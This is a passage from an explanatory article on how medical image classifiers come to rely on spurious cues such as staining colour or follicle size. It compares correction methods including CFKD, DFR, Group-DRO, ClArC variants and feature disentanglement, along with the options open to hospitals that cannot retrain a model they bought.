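The teacher's judgement is essential. On synthetic images of squares, a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, while a human teacher improved it. The team tried a human teacher only on these images. In most experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A hospital with such data could train its classifier on them directly, so these experiments show what CFKD can do with a nearly ideal teacher, not how well it works with a pathologist. The workload could also be considerable.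 Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. At the pace of the dermatologists in the skin audit, judging 4,000 pairs would take 100 hours, although a yes-or-no judgement should be quicker than listing differences.

The choice of generator matters as much. On tissue images from two hospitals, where staining colour correlated with the diagnosis, CFKD with the gradient-based generator SCE raised average accuracy across the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7%. Accuracy stayed at 55.3% with an older generator, ACE, and fell to 48.4% with DiME and 50.8% with FastDiME. The teacher was the same type throughout, so good feedback did not make up for unsuitable counterfactuals.

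The team's most realistic test used 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles. The classifier had to separate resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before the correction and the cells inside it afterwards. This is the desired result if size had been the shortcut.

### Methods that need group labels

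Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four methods that need to know which training images contain the cue: Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), Group-DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. DFR retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each combination of diagnosis and cue. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both start by finding the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC then removes that direction from every image's values, while RR-ClArC retrains the classifier with a penalty for responding to it.

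They deliberately made the task difficult. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each rare group. The tissue data had two rare groups in the "two-sided" version, where the hospital predicted both diagnoses, and one in the "one-sided" version. The table gives the four methods' average accuracy across the groups, with worst-group accuracy in brackets, when they had perfect labels for the cue.

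| Method | Tissue, two-sided | Tissue, one-sided | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.3% (9.2%) | 75.4% (42.1%) | 72.5% (48.1%) |
| DFR | 63.2% (23.0%) | 81.8% (60.5%) | 82.7% (70.8%) |
| Group-DRO | 72.6% (53.9%) | 81.0% (75.6%) | 79.2% (66.7%) |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% (62.6%) | 81.5% (65.3%) | 76.6% (66.7%) |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% (68.7%) | 75.1% (54.9%) | 79.8% (66.7%) |
| CFKD | 78.7% (45.9%) | 75.4% (36.2%) | 83.9% (66.7%) |

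CFKD had the highest average in six of the study's nine tests, but five of those six used squares or photographs of faces. It never had the highest average on the tissue images, and in the one-sided version it left the average unchanged and lowered the worst group's score. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the evaluation is not independent. The other methods received perfect labels for the cue, while CFKD received a teacher trained on unbiased data, so each side had an advantage.

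Someone has to produce the labels. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps, and got usable labels for only five of the nine tests. For some tissue images, it picked out a black bar instead of the staining colour. The bar appeared in only one class, so it may have been a second shortcut. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC's average accuracy dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. CFKD avoids this problem because its teacher labels diagnoses rather than cues. According to Bender and colleagues, it also works when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, which leaves the other methods with no rare group to learn from.

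### Choosing a corrected model with few exceptions

Most correction methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, so developers train many versions and keep the one that does best on the validation images. If a rare group has only two validation images, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average accuracy across four groups by 12.5 percentage points. A version that guesses on that group has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right, so about five out of 20 such versions would score 100% on it.

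This happened even with the follicles, where the rare groups were larger. The P-ClArC version that Delzer and Bender chose had an average accuracy of 76.6% on the test images. Another version, which differed only in how it calculated the cue's direction, would have reached 81.1%. Validation results for RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels were so uninformative that the choice was close to random.

Developers should therefore set aside some of the exceptions for validation, although this leaves fewer for training. Edited images could enlarge the validation set, but they would favour versions of the model that have adapted to the image generator. The final test should still use data from real patients.

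### Separating the cue inside the network

Feature disentanglement tries to separate the cue from the disease inside the network, without generating any images. Müller and Berens compared several versions. In most of them, the network turns an image into two lists of numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂. One output layer predicts the disease from *z*₁ and another predicts the cue from *z*₂. Training minimises

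*L* = *L*_class + λ · *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *L*_class is the average error of the two predictions and *D* measures how strongly the lists depend on each other. If *D* is close to zero, *z*₁ should contain little information about the cue, so the diagnosis cannot rest on it.

The result depends on the choice of *D*. Distance correlation and mutual information are zero only if the two lists are independent. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how the values in the lists are distributed, so it would be about zero even if *z*₁ and *z*₂ were identical. Another approach uses a single list and trains the network so that the cue can't be predicted from it.

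The benchmark used handwritten digits, retinal scans and 100,014 chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the disease was effusion and the cue was the patient's sex. The correction methods improved classification when the spurious correlation in the training data was strong. Combining disentanglement with upsampling gave the best results and took about as much computation as upsampling alone. Some methods classified similarly well but differed in how well they separated the cue, so accuracy alone was not enough to judge the separation.

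Disentanglement suits cues that are recorded but hard to draw in an image, such as the scanner or the patient's sex. It avoids the side effects of a generator, but it needs a label for the cue, so it cannot find cues that nobody has identified. It also removes information whether or not the classifier was using it. Kim and colleagues found that a network can encode sex clearly while hardly using it for diagnosis. Removing a cue that is partly legitimate evidence, such as heart size for edema, can make the diagnosis worse.

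### When retraining is impossible

A hospital that has bought a classifier usually cannot retrain it, but some methods alter a finished network. Müller and Berens mention pruning, which removes the internal units associated with biased predictions, and P-ClArC can sometimes work without further training. Both require access to the network's internals, and without it the hospital can change only how it uses the classifier.

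A clinic can restrict a model's use to patients for whom the cue is absent or harmless. If a skin classifier responds to ink, for example, the clinic could use it only on unmarked lesions. This doesn't help when a model relies on chest drains, because the patients without a drain are the ones who still need the diagnosis.

The hospital can also standardise how staff take the images, for example by fixing the lamp and the camera's white balance or by photographing lesions before anyone marks them. Consistent colour could prevent many arbitrary differences between patients' scores, but the model would still rely on colour. If every photograph had the tint that DeepDerm associates with benign lesions, every score would be too low, and the hospital would have to set the threshold using its own images.

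Either measure needs to be tested on patients from the hospital that will use the classifier, including enough patients whom the cue is likely to mislead. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 diseased patients in each group. Few hospitals will have that many patients with a rare combination, so most may need to pool cases with other hospitals.

Regulation gives only general guidance on shortcuts. Müller and Berens note that the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI both stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Bender and colleagues add that the EU interprets the OECD's principles on AI as requiring information on how systems make decisions. These aims do not specify which cues a developer should test or how much reliance on them is acceptable. A hospital should therefore ask the supplier which cues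 it edited, how much the scores changed, and how the classifier performed on real patients with and without each cue.
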